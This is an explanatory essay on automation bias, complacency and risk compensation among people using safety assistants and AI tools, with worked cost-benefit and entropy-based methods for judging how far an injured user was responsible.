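Complacency is much harder to identify in an accident than in an experiment. On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people and leaving one survivor. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. US accident investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have caught the error. The system that should have warned them that the plane was not ready for take-off was not working.

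Prinzel presents the crash as partly a case of complacent reliance on automation. That is possible, but the wreckage would have been the same if the crew had simply forgotten the checklist. To show reliance, an investigator would need some sign that the pilots skipped the checklist because they expected a warning if anything was wrong, such as a remark on the cockpit recording or a habit that colleagues had seen before.

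Incident reports suggest that distraction is a more common problem than over-reliance on automation. In an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, which Gawron reproduces, distraction by another task was the most frequent reason for a failure to monitor, and over-reliance was a separate, less frequent category. The two are hard to separate, though, because pilots can let themselves become absorbed in another task only if they think the aircraft will fly safely without their attention.

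### Following a machine that is wrong

A safety assistant can fail by giving no warning or by giving bad advice, and research on automation bias covers both. Researchers call the person's mistake an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students in a flight simulation. Half had only the instruments, which the researchers said were always right. The other half also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

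The magazine Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The 59% and 97% response rates cover only the events on which the aid failed, so whether people are safer with such an aid depends on how often it fails. If students responded to every event that the aid did announce, an aid that missed one event in 20 would give an overall response rate of about 98% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.59), slightly better than the 97% without it. Under the same assumption, the aid lowers the overall response rate once it misses more than about 7% of events. An assistant can therefore make its users safer overall and still cause one of them to miss a danger in plain view.

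Professional pilots made the same errors. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments read normal. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they had said they would want more evidence than a single warning message. Shutting it down is perhaps understandable, since ignoring a real fire would be so much worse. But the pilots also confidently remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, which is harder to explain as caution. Such false memories can mislead investigators who depend on interviews.

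### How the error happens

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong decision alone whether the person skipped the check or made it and disregarded the result. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that can separate the two. Participants look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something breaks, an aid names the fault, and participants can verify its diagnosis by clicking on two to four readings, which each stay visible for ten seconds. Participants have to click to see a reading, so the researchers know which ones each person looked at.

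In two earlier experiments of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings needed to verify it, and participants who had never seen the aid fail checked less, which looks very much like complacency. Manzey and colleagues found that some people made the same error even after opening the readings. Some of them discounted what they saw in favour of the aid's diagnosis, while others seem to have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

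Jovchevski and colleagues describe a weak form of automation bias, in which people skip the check, and a strong form, in which they discount the evidence. People can also look at the evidence without taking it in, which doesn't fit neatly into either form. A hospital's log may show that a doctor opened the right scan even though the doctor never registered what was on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the errors increase as the aid takes over more of the decision. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots made worse errors if it indicated where the ice was and recommended what to do than if it only indicated where the ice was. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, with 56 engineering students, automation bias did not differ between an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the repairs, and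 one that carried them out once the student agreed. All three versions improved performance and reduced the workload when they worked.

### Whether people can simply try harder

Reminding everyone to check is the usual response to an accident of this kind, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. It also concluded that practice alone does not cure complacency and that experts are prone to both. The first conclusion is a little too strong. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense if the training taught people to question recommendations, because in an omission error there is no recommendation to question. A second crew member did not reduce either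 type of error.

Accountability has had uneven effects. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both types. The same kind of instruction made no significant difference to the pilots in the 1998 study. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of instruction, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this is a correlation found afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

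Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" is part of the problem because it makes training seem like the natural remedy, when several of the mechanisms have little to do with how much people choose to rely on the computer. A radiologist may search a region of an X-ray less thoroughly when the computer hasn't marked it, without deciding to trust the computer.

### The 2010 model

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combines complacency and automation bias in one model based on attention. In this model, a person's tendency to rely on a machine depends partly on their attitudes and partly on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. This tendency affects behaviour mainly when something else demands the person's attention, for instance when the workload is high. The person then looks at the underlying information less often, or looks at it without processing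 it properly.

If the machine is working, nothing goes wrong, and the person's tendency to rely on it grows a little stronger. If it fails by staying silent, the result is an omission error, and if it gives wrong advice, the result is a commission error. A failure that the person notices weakens the tendency. Manzey and colleagues later found that one failure has more effect than a run of correct diagnoses, but users of a very reliable product may go years without noticing a failure.

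The model explains most of the results above, including Thackray and Touchstone's null result, since their students had little else to do. It also implies that a person who has an accident may have been behaving just as they had on hundreds of days when nothing happened, and as other users still do. This is a reason to ask how other people use the same assistant before calling one user careless, though it does not settle whether the behaviour was reasonable.

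The model is less convincing when people have no competing task. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home in the evening can check the answer, and often has nothing more urgent to do. Jovchevski and colleagues mention two other kinds of explanation, that people follow the machine as a mental shortcut to save effort and that they trust it too much. Both probably matter more for advice than for alarms.

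### Drivers on real roads

Nearly all of the classic experiments lasted a few hours and involved no real danger. Field studies of driver assistance follow people for weeks in real traffic, where they have good reason to care about the outcome. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could control its speed and stay in its lane. With the lane-keeping system on, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, at the end of the month as at the start. By then they were also about twelve times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

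The model predicts this increase over the month for a system that rarely fails. However, there were only ten drivers, and they chose when to switch the system on. If they used it mainly on quiet stretches of motorway, the road explains some of the difference from manual driving. The road is less likely to explain the change over time, unless the drivers also became more selective about where they used the system.

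Drivers learn how a car's attention warnings work, so the warnings do not entirely solve this problem. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Over time they did more things unrelated to driving and fitted them between the warnings. A log of prompt responses to every warning is therefore weak evidence that the driver was watching the road.

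Sharpe and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems improve, because people supervising a more reliable system have less reason to stay engaged and are less prepared when it fails. They also suspect that people who monitor an AI system as a team will each assume that a colleague or the system will catch a problem. Both predictions are plausible, but Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that very little research has tested the second.

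### Doctors using AI

Medical studies have the advantage that the correct answer is usually known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

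Automation bias also occurs with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received correct advice. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether the training helped, but the training was not enough to prevent the effect.

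AI assistance may also affect how doctors work when it is switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the 648 examinations after.

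Budzyń and colleagues interpret the drop in detection rates as a possible loss of skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, which would be closer to complacency, and nobody can tell from detection rates which it was. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or in workload could account for part of the drop. If the effect is real, it matters for injuries that happen when an assistant is unavailable, because the user may then be less careful than someone who never had one.

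### People using chatbots

Chatbot users often have nothing to monitor, so what matters is whether they think about an answer before accepting it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Because these are self-reports, the survey is better evidence of how much effort people thought they had made than of how many errors they missed.

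Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments in which 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles where the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with participants who had no chatbot, they did about 25 percentage points better when it was right and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but did not eliminate it.

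Participants in this experiment did not have to fly a simulated aircraft at the same time, and they had all the information they needed to work out the answer, so competition for attention cannot be the main explanation. A fluent answer probably removes the feeling that there is still something to work out.

Chatbot users do not always defer, however. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues often ignored correct suggestions. One likely reason is that those models left people to choose among several conditions, whereas each of Shaw and Nave's puzzles had one correct answer and their chatbot gave a single answer. An investigator should therefore look at how the assistant presented its advice before assuming that the user accepted it uncritically, which is much more likely with a single firm recommendation than with a list of possibilities.

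### Taking more risk because one feels protected

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. As with complacency, a safety product makes people less careful, but in a different way. A complacent driver stops checking for danger, while a driver who compensates may still watch the road intently but creates more danger by going faster or following more closely.

The classic evidence comes from a study of a Munich taxi company, Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (1994). The company had fitted some of its taxis with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. The taxis were otherwise the same. They had 747 accidents over three years, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than the others, nor were their accidents less severe. Instruments in some of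 the taxis recorded more hard braking by drivers with anti-lock brakes. Observers posing as ordinary passengers, who didn't know which brakes a taxi had, noted that these drivers also cornered more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately.

The study is unusually good because it measured driving behaviour as well as accidents, and because neither the drivers nor the observers could easily have biased the comparison. But taxi drivers earn more if they get to the next fare sooner, so they had a stronger reason than most people to drive faster when they had better brakes. They also drove all day, so they had plenty of time to learn what the brakes could do.

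Results for ordinary drivers are less dramatic. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a study for the US road safety regulator, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced a car's overall risk of being in a crash by about 6%. The brakes made almost no difference to fatal crashes, because fewer collisions with pedestrians and with other vehicles on wet roads were offset by more cars running off the road. The extra run-off-road crashes could be due to risk compensation. They could also have happened because anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so drivers who swerved in an emergency were able to steer off the road.

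The evidence on cycle helmets, another popular example, is mostly against risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies that had looked for it among helmet wearers. Eighteen found no support for it, three had mixed results and two supported it. These results would be very hard to explain if people always adjusted their behaviour to restore some preferred level of risk, as the strongest versions of the theory hold.

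Hedlund (2000) argues in *Risky business* that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain from taking more risk, and they are free to change their behaviour. An airbag hidden in the steering wheel is easy to overlook, so drivers are less likely to compensate for it. Many AI safety assistants meet all four conditions, since the user sees or hears them constantly and can respond by driving closer to the car in front or setting out later in the day.

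That makes risk compensation plausible in a particular case, but it still needs evidence. The closer following that Song and Wolfe describe could be compensation, but the collision warnings might also have taught those drivers that they had been leaving more room than they needed. For an injured driver, the best evidence would be the car's records of speed and following distance from the weeks before and after the system was switched on. Without that comparison, the claim that someone took more risk because of the assistant is a guess about what the person was thinking.

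## Deciding whether the person was right to rely, and how much of the outcome was theirs

Someone who was injured while relying on an assistant may have been careless, or may have made a sensible choice that turned out badly. An investigator can't tell which from the injury alone, so they need a standard for how much checking was enough. They also need to assess separately how much of the outcome was the person's own doing, and Douer and Meyer's scale of causal responsibility is one way to measure that.

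### What a missed failure shows

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to how researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. Even an ideal observer, who divides attention among several things in the best possible way, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure appears. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person checked less than the ideal observer would have. If a lifeguard has to watch two pools and a swimmer goes under in one while she is looking at the other, the fault may lie with the staffing.

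Moray and Inagaki also thought that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

The objection applies to the 1993 flight simulation, which recorded how many failures participants noticed but did not establish how often they should have checked. The results still suggest that some participants did not check at the ideal rate, since they noticed about as few failures with a poor monitor as with a better one, even though the poor one needed more checking. Later researchers have accounted for the objection in their definitions. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as sub-optimal monitoring.

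The space-capsule experiments come closer to meeting the objection because they recorded which readings each participant skipped. But the ideal observer might not check every reading every time. If the aid is nearly always right and the person has other urgent work, skipping a reading could be the better choice.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, called complacency a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to describe what people do and spend less effort inferring states of mind.

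Dekker later added, in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), that the 2010 model of complacency and bias is circular, applying a warning by the psychologist John Flach. If accident investigators conclude that a pilot missed a failure because she was complacent, but their only evidence of complacency is that she missed it, they haven't explained why she missed it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the folk-model criticism in 2008. They defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and that none is just another name for performance. For example, a pilot can distrust a machine and still miss its failure.

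The reply is convincing where researchers measure how much people check separately from how much they miss. They can then test the claim that people who check less miss more, and it is a real explanation if it holds. But the critics are right about many accident reports, because investigators often know only that someone missed something. Complacency can also be found in so many cases that the label gives a manager little idea of what to change. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators who looked at track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them.

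Aerossurance also describes a more useful proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, that investigators establish whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, track workers walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done the same earlier that day without trouble. They later agreed that complacency was a factor, but it is more informative to say that the earlier walk had probably lowered their estimate of the risk. People who underestimate a risk need better information, while people who knowingly accept it have made a trade-off that others can examine.

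### A test for relying on silence

An investigator can turn Moray and Inagaki's objection into a practical test by estimating how much harm checking the assistant's output prevents and how much of a burden checking is. A person should check when the harm prevented, on average, outweighs the burden.

Suppose a danger is present in 1% of the situations where people use an assistant, and the assistant misses 10% of dangers and gives false alarms in 10% of safe situations. In 100,000 uses, there are 1,000 dangerous situations and 99,000 safe ones. The assistant stays silent in 100 of the dangerous situations and 89,100 of the safe ones, so a danger is present in 0.11% of the cases where it is silent. It warns 10,800 times, and 900 of those warnings, or 8.3%, are real.

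Suppose an injury costs 10,000 units of money, a check costs 5, and a check catches 80% of dangers. Checking when the assistant gives no warning then prevents about 9 of harm on average (0.0011 × 0.8 × 10,000), so the person should check. If the assistant missed only 1% of dangers, the same check would prevent about 0.9 of harm, which is less than it costs. The person should check only if the miss rate is above about 5.6%.

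| Situation | Risk that a danger is present | Average harm a check prevents | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 80 | Yes |
| Silence, assistant misses 10% | 0.11% | 9 | Yes |
| Silence, assistant misses 1% | 0.011% | 0.9 | No |
| Warning, assistant misses 10% | 8.3% | 667 | Yes |

With the better assistant, people who behave ideally still get hurt. It misses 100 dangers in a million uses, and ideal users catch none of them because they never check when the assistant gives no warning. An investigator who met only those 100 people would find that none had checked, and might well call them all complacent.

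Ignoring a warning is much harder to defend in this example. Although eleven out of twelve warnings are false, a check that costs 5 prevents 667 of expected harm. If the only possible response were to abandon a trip at a cost of 1,000, the warning alone would not justify it, because the expected harm is 833.

The figures have to fit the person's actual situation. If the person can see something that raises the risk from 1% to 10%, such as fresh cracks in the snow, checking when the assistant stays silent is worth about 10, even with the better assistant. The assistant's good general record is then a poor excuse for not checking.

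The 80% may also be too high, because people may miss the same dangers that the assistant misses. Fog, for example, can hide a pedestrian from both a car's camera and its driver. If a check catches only 40% of the dangers the assistant misses, its value with the poorer assistant drops from 9 to 4.5, and the check is no longer worth making.

The downside of a check includes whatever the person stops watching to make it. A driver who turns to confirm what a blind-spot light shows has taken their eyes off the road ahead. Nobody can monitor closely for hours, either. The ideal observer in this test should therefore have ordinary human attention, because otherwise nearly everyone would count as careless.

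### Learned Hand's formula

The test closely resembles a formula for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The man in charge of a barge had been away for 21 hours when it broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when B is less than P × L.

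A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so its burden, B, should be compared with the harm it would prevent. In the example, B is 5. Failing to check the poorer assistant is negligent because checking would prevent 9 in harm, but failing to check the better one is not, because checking would prevent only 0.9. The formula suits injured users fairly well, because Hand applied it to the barge's owner, who was claiming for the loss and whose own lack of care was in dispute.

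American juries seldom work through such figures. They usually have to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and few makers publish a miss rate that a jury could use. The formula can still help show where the two sides disagree. They may agree on what an injury costs and how long a check takes, and disagree only about how often the assistant fails.

A common objection is that the formula puts convenience and injury on the same scale. This matters more for a mountain guide, who saves the effort of a check while the client runs part of the risk, than for people who skip a check and run the risk themselves. Someone who thinks that people owe others more care than they owe themselves would want the guide to check even when the formula slightly favors skipping the check.

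### When the user has the wrong miss rate

People can reason only from the miss rate they have grounds to believe. Suppose an assistant misses 10% of dangers but its maker advertises 1%. At the advertised rate, checking for danger when the assistant gives no warning is worth 0.9, which is less than the effort it takes, so a careful user skips the check. At the true rate the check is worth 9, and skipping it is a mistake. The user still acted reasonably on the information available, even though the assistant was not reliable enough to justify it. Whoever supplied the false figure is responsible for the error.

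A maker can also mislead people with a true statement. If a danger is present in only 1% of situations, a device that never warns is "99% accurate" but misses every danger.

Users cannot easily discover the real rate. In this example, an assistant that misses 10% of dangers fails to warn of one about once in 1,000 uses. After 1,000 uses, nearly three years at one a day, there is still a 37% chance that it has missed nothing. For an assistant that misses 1%, the chance is 90%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the advertised figure is right.

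Misses are much more informative. The chance of two or more misses in 1,000 uses is about 26% if the assistant misses 10% of dangers, but only 0.5% if it misses 1%. A user who has noticed two misses and still trusts the advertised figure has a weaker excuse. Investigators should therefore ask about earlier failures as well as what the maker promised.

### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out the mathematics behind their scale of causal responsibility. They demonstrated it on autonomous weapons, but it applies to any system that advises a person. The scale is based on how well the person's action can be predicted from the assistant's output alone. If the prediction is always right, the person has added nothing of their own.

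The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. For an action X with several possible values x, each with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If a person takes each of two actions half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If they take one of them 99% of the time, it is 0.08 bits, because an observer would almost always guess right. If they always do the same thing, it is zero.

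Let X be the person's action and Y the assistant's output. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the output. The person's causal share is

H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y).

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the action and the output taken together. Two of the later preprints on the model mistakenly give H(X) as the last term of the formula.

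Suppose an assistant warns half the time, and a person follows it 95% of the time, both when it warns and when it doesn't. The person then takes precautions half the time, so the entropy of their action, H(X), is 1 bit. Once the assistant's output is known, the entropy of the action is 0.29 bits, so the person's causal share is 0.29. If the person followed the assistant 99% of the time, their share would fall to 0.08.

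A person who departs from the advice once in 20 times has a share of 0.29, not 0.05, because rare departures are hard to predict and so carry a lot of information. The share is therefore not proportional to how often the person departs from the advice, which is a good reason not to read 0.29 as 29% of the damages under comparative fault.

The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. Someone who always does the opposite of what the assistant recommends has a share of zero, since their actions are perfectly predictable from its output. Someone who ignores it and tosses a coin has a share of 1. A high share means the person acted independently of the assistant, which may or may not have been wise.

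Douer and Meyer worked out what share of the outcome should be attributed to a rational user who knows how good the assistant is. The share depends mainly on how well the user and the assistant can each distinguish danger from harmless conditions (their sensitivity). The user's share is below 20% when the assistant is more than twice as sensitive as the user, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the user's share is 40% to 60% if both are fairly accurate. It rises to 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor assistant adds little to what even a poor observer can see.

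The user's share also depends on whether the designer and the user weigh misses against false alarms in the same way. If they set very different thresholds for raising the alarm, the user should rely less on the assistant, even when it is by far the better detector. When the assistant is three times as sensitive as the user, such a difference raises the user's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A user who often overrides an excellent detector may therefore be acting sensibly if the designer tuned it for priorities the user doesn't share.

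### Two laboratory tests

These predictions assume a perfectly rational user, and Douer and Meyer tested them on real people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first experiment, 60 students did the factory inspection task. They judged each item from the length of a rectangle on a screen, while a green or red square showed an automatic aid's classification. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. The researchers made the overlap small for half of the students and, for the other half, large enough that even an attentive person often misjudged items.

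Every student checked 100 items with a weaker aid and 100 with a better one. The first 50 items with each aid were mainly practice. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting an intact one. The researchers then calculated each student's actual causal share from the student's choices.

In the second experiment, all 30 students had the large overlap, and both aids were as sensitive as the better one in the first experiment. One aid used the threshold that suited the students' own payoffs. The other used a very low threshold and flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones.

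| Experiment | Person's ability | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| First | Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| First | High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| First | High | Better | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Low | Better, matching threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Low | Better, very low threshold | 73% | 85% |

The predictions were good except when people of low ability had a better aid that shared their priorities. In both experiments, these people should have left nearly everything to the aid, but they kept almost half of the decision for themselves, which made their results worse. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square without looking at the rectangle. Douer and Meyer conclude that these people overestimated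 their own ability, as people in earlier experiments had done.

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. However, a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. A line fitted through the six pairs shows the measured share rising by only about six points for every ten that the model predicted. The model ranks situations well by how much people contribute, but it underestimates how much of the decision they keep when they should defer.

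The students relied too little on the machine, whereas most people in the complacency experiments relied on theirs too much. Competition for attention probably explains much of the difference. The students had a single task and learned after every item whether they had been right, which is true of few drivers or chatbot users. The result is still a reason for investigators not to assume that more human judgment would have prevented an injury. If the person was much worse than the assistant at spotting the danger, more reliance on their own judgment could have led to more injuries overall.

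### An alert in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. A sensor signals the control room when a container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and wrongly signals that a full container is empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

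Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so an alert is true 99.975% of the time. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes the container still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that the alert is right. Climbing up to look delays production by 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels, while wrongly flushing a container costs 5,040. For an operator who doubts the alert, looking therefore prevents only about 11 shekels of loss on average, much less than the 750 it costs. The best policy is always to obey the alert, and an operator who does so has a causal share of zero.

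The researchers then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. Four of the five staff members they asked held the operator fully responsible. The fifth, a control-room operator, disagreed. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal but suggest that people blame operators for outcomes the operators had no real part in deciding.

The staff's argument has some merit despite the calculated value of zero. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts about four hours. The supervisor objected that the operator could have consulted him, and a phone call takes much less effort than a climb. The calculation compares obeying the alert only with a 15-minute inspection, not with a phone call. It also uses the average reliability of alerts, although this one came when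 a true alert was very unlikely. If the operator knew when the container had been filled, obeying at once was probably a mistake.

### Judging a single event

The entropy measure averages over many decisions, but an investigator usually has only one to assess. Douer and Meyer therefore added two measures for single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other, the reasonableness score, rates the person's action.

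The information measure compares three estimates of the probability of danger. One uses only the assistant's output, one uses only what the person observed, and one combines them in the best possible way. If the combined estimate is close to the person's own and far from the assistant's, the person supplied most of the information. The exact formula is

D(combined, assistant) / [D(combined, assistant) + D(combined, person)],

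where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a danger is present 20% of the time, and the assistant has given a warning. The warning alone would put the probability of danger at 72%. But the person has seen something very typical of harmless conditions, which alone would put it at 1%. The warning and the observation together put it at 8%. This is much closer to the person's 1% than to the assistant's 72%, so the person's share of the information is 79%, although the assistant is the better detector in general.

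The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. To judge the decision, Douer and Meyer assign values to the possible results. A correct decision of either kind is worth 10, reacting to a false alarm costs 10, and ignoring a real danger costs 20. With an 8% chance of danger, ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it has an expected value of −8.4. The reasonableness score is

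e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action).

Ignoring the warning was the best action, so it scores 1, or fully reasonable. Acting on the warning would have scored almost zero. A person who decides this way will ignore a real danger in 8% of such cases without doing anything wrong.

The score is useful because it separates the quality of a decision from its result, which people find hard to do after an injury. An investigator can trust a score of exactly 1, but values between 0 and 1 are much less reliable because they depend on the units. In the earlier example with the poorer assistant, skipping a check that costs 5 and prevents 9 is worse than checking by about 4. That choice has a reasonableness score of about 0.02 if the amounts are entered in dollars and 0.96 if they are entered in hundreds of dollars. An investigator should not present 0.96 to a court as "96% reasonable"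 without a defensible reason for the scale.

Both single-event measures also start from the information the person had, so a person who negligently never looked can easily escape blame. With no observation of their own, their best estimate is the assistant's, so their share of the information is zero and following the assistant scores 1. The investigator therefore has to decide first whether the person should have looked, using the calculation about checking after silence.

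### Why a small share does not settle the matter

The entropy measure requires the assistant, the person and the surroundings to behave in much the same way throughout the period the data covers. Learning, fatigue and software updates break this condition. If a driver pays less attention every week, a single figure for the month would average out the change an investigator wants to see. Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share separately for different periods and checking whether it settles.

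The models also leave out time. A driver with half a second to react and a driver with ten seconds get the same share of responsibility if their choices have the same statistics. Douer and Meyer find that a person who must approve every action has the same share as one who can only veto it, as long as time plays no part. In practice the two jobs may be very different, because a person who is slow to veto has in effect approved. The laboratory evidence is also narrow, because the participants were all Israeli students, mostly in engineering, and the task was to judge rectangles.

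A more basic limit is that a causal share describes what a person contributed without showing what they should have contributed. Suppose a hospital employs a doctor to review an AI system's readings of scans, and she approves every reading without opening a single scan. Her causal share is zero because she neglected her duty, so the zero can't excuse her. A colleague who studies every scan and finds that the system was right each time also has a share of zero. Only the log of which scans each doctor opened can distinguish the two. The person in the 2023 example, by contrast, supplied 79% of the information and was not at fault at all.

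If the design of the job leaves a supervisor with only a small share of the outcome, that can still help their defence. Douer and Meyer discuss the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can comply by adding an employee to the process, but the employee will mostly rely on the software's information and may change very little. If the person has no independent information, or is far less accurate than the system, the model predicts a share near zero however conscientious the person is.

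An employer can make that prediction before anyone gets hurt. If it shows that a reviewer could hardly ever improve on the software, the employer has good reason to give the reviewer better information or a different job. The employer would also have a weak case for blaming the reviewer later for missing an error.

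## How an assistant changes the sense of responsibility, and whom others blame

After an injury, most people judge whose fault it was without calculating how much the user contributed to the outcome. The Mount Shasta hikers blamed themselves for relying too much on AI, and most of the staff interviewed at the Israeli dairy blamed the operator for obeying a false alert. These judgments affect who apologises, who loses a job and how a jury divides fault, so an investigator should know what makes them harsher or more lenient.

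In some experiments, people hold the human less responsible when an AI is involved, and in others they hold the human more responsible. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared different things.

### When only one option is left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as a camera failure, and then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience one.

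People left with a single action felt less morally responsible for the crash than people in the other three groups. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt less sure that they had understood the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ detectably. It seems that people can still feel responsible after losing most of their options, as long as they have one real alternative. Rejecting every action apparently did not count as a real alternative, since people did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

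Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ measurably between the groups. The ratings of the AI are less clear. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups, so some responsibility may have shifted to the AI.

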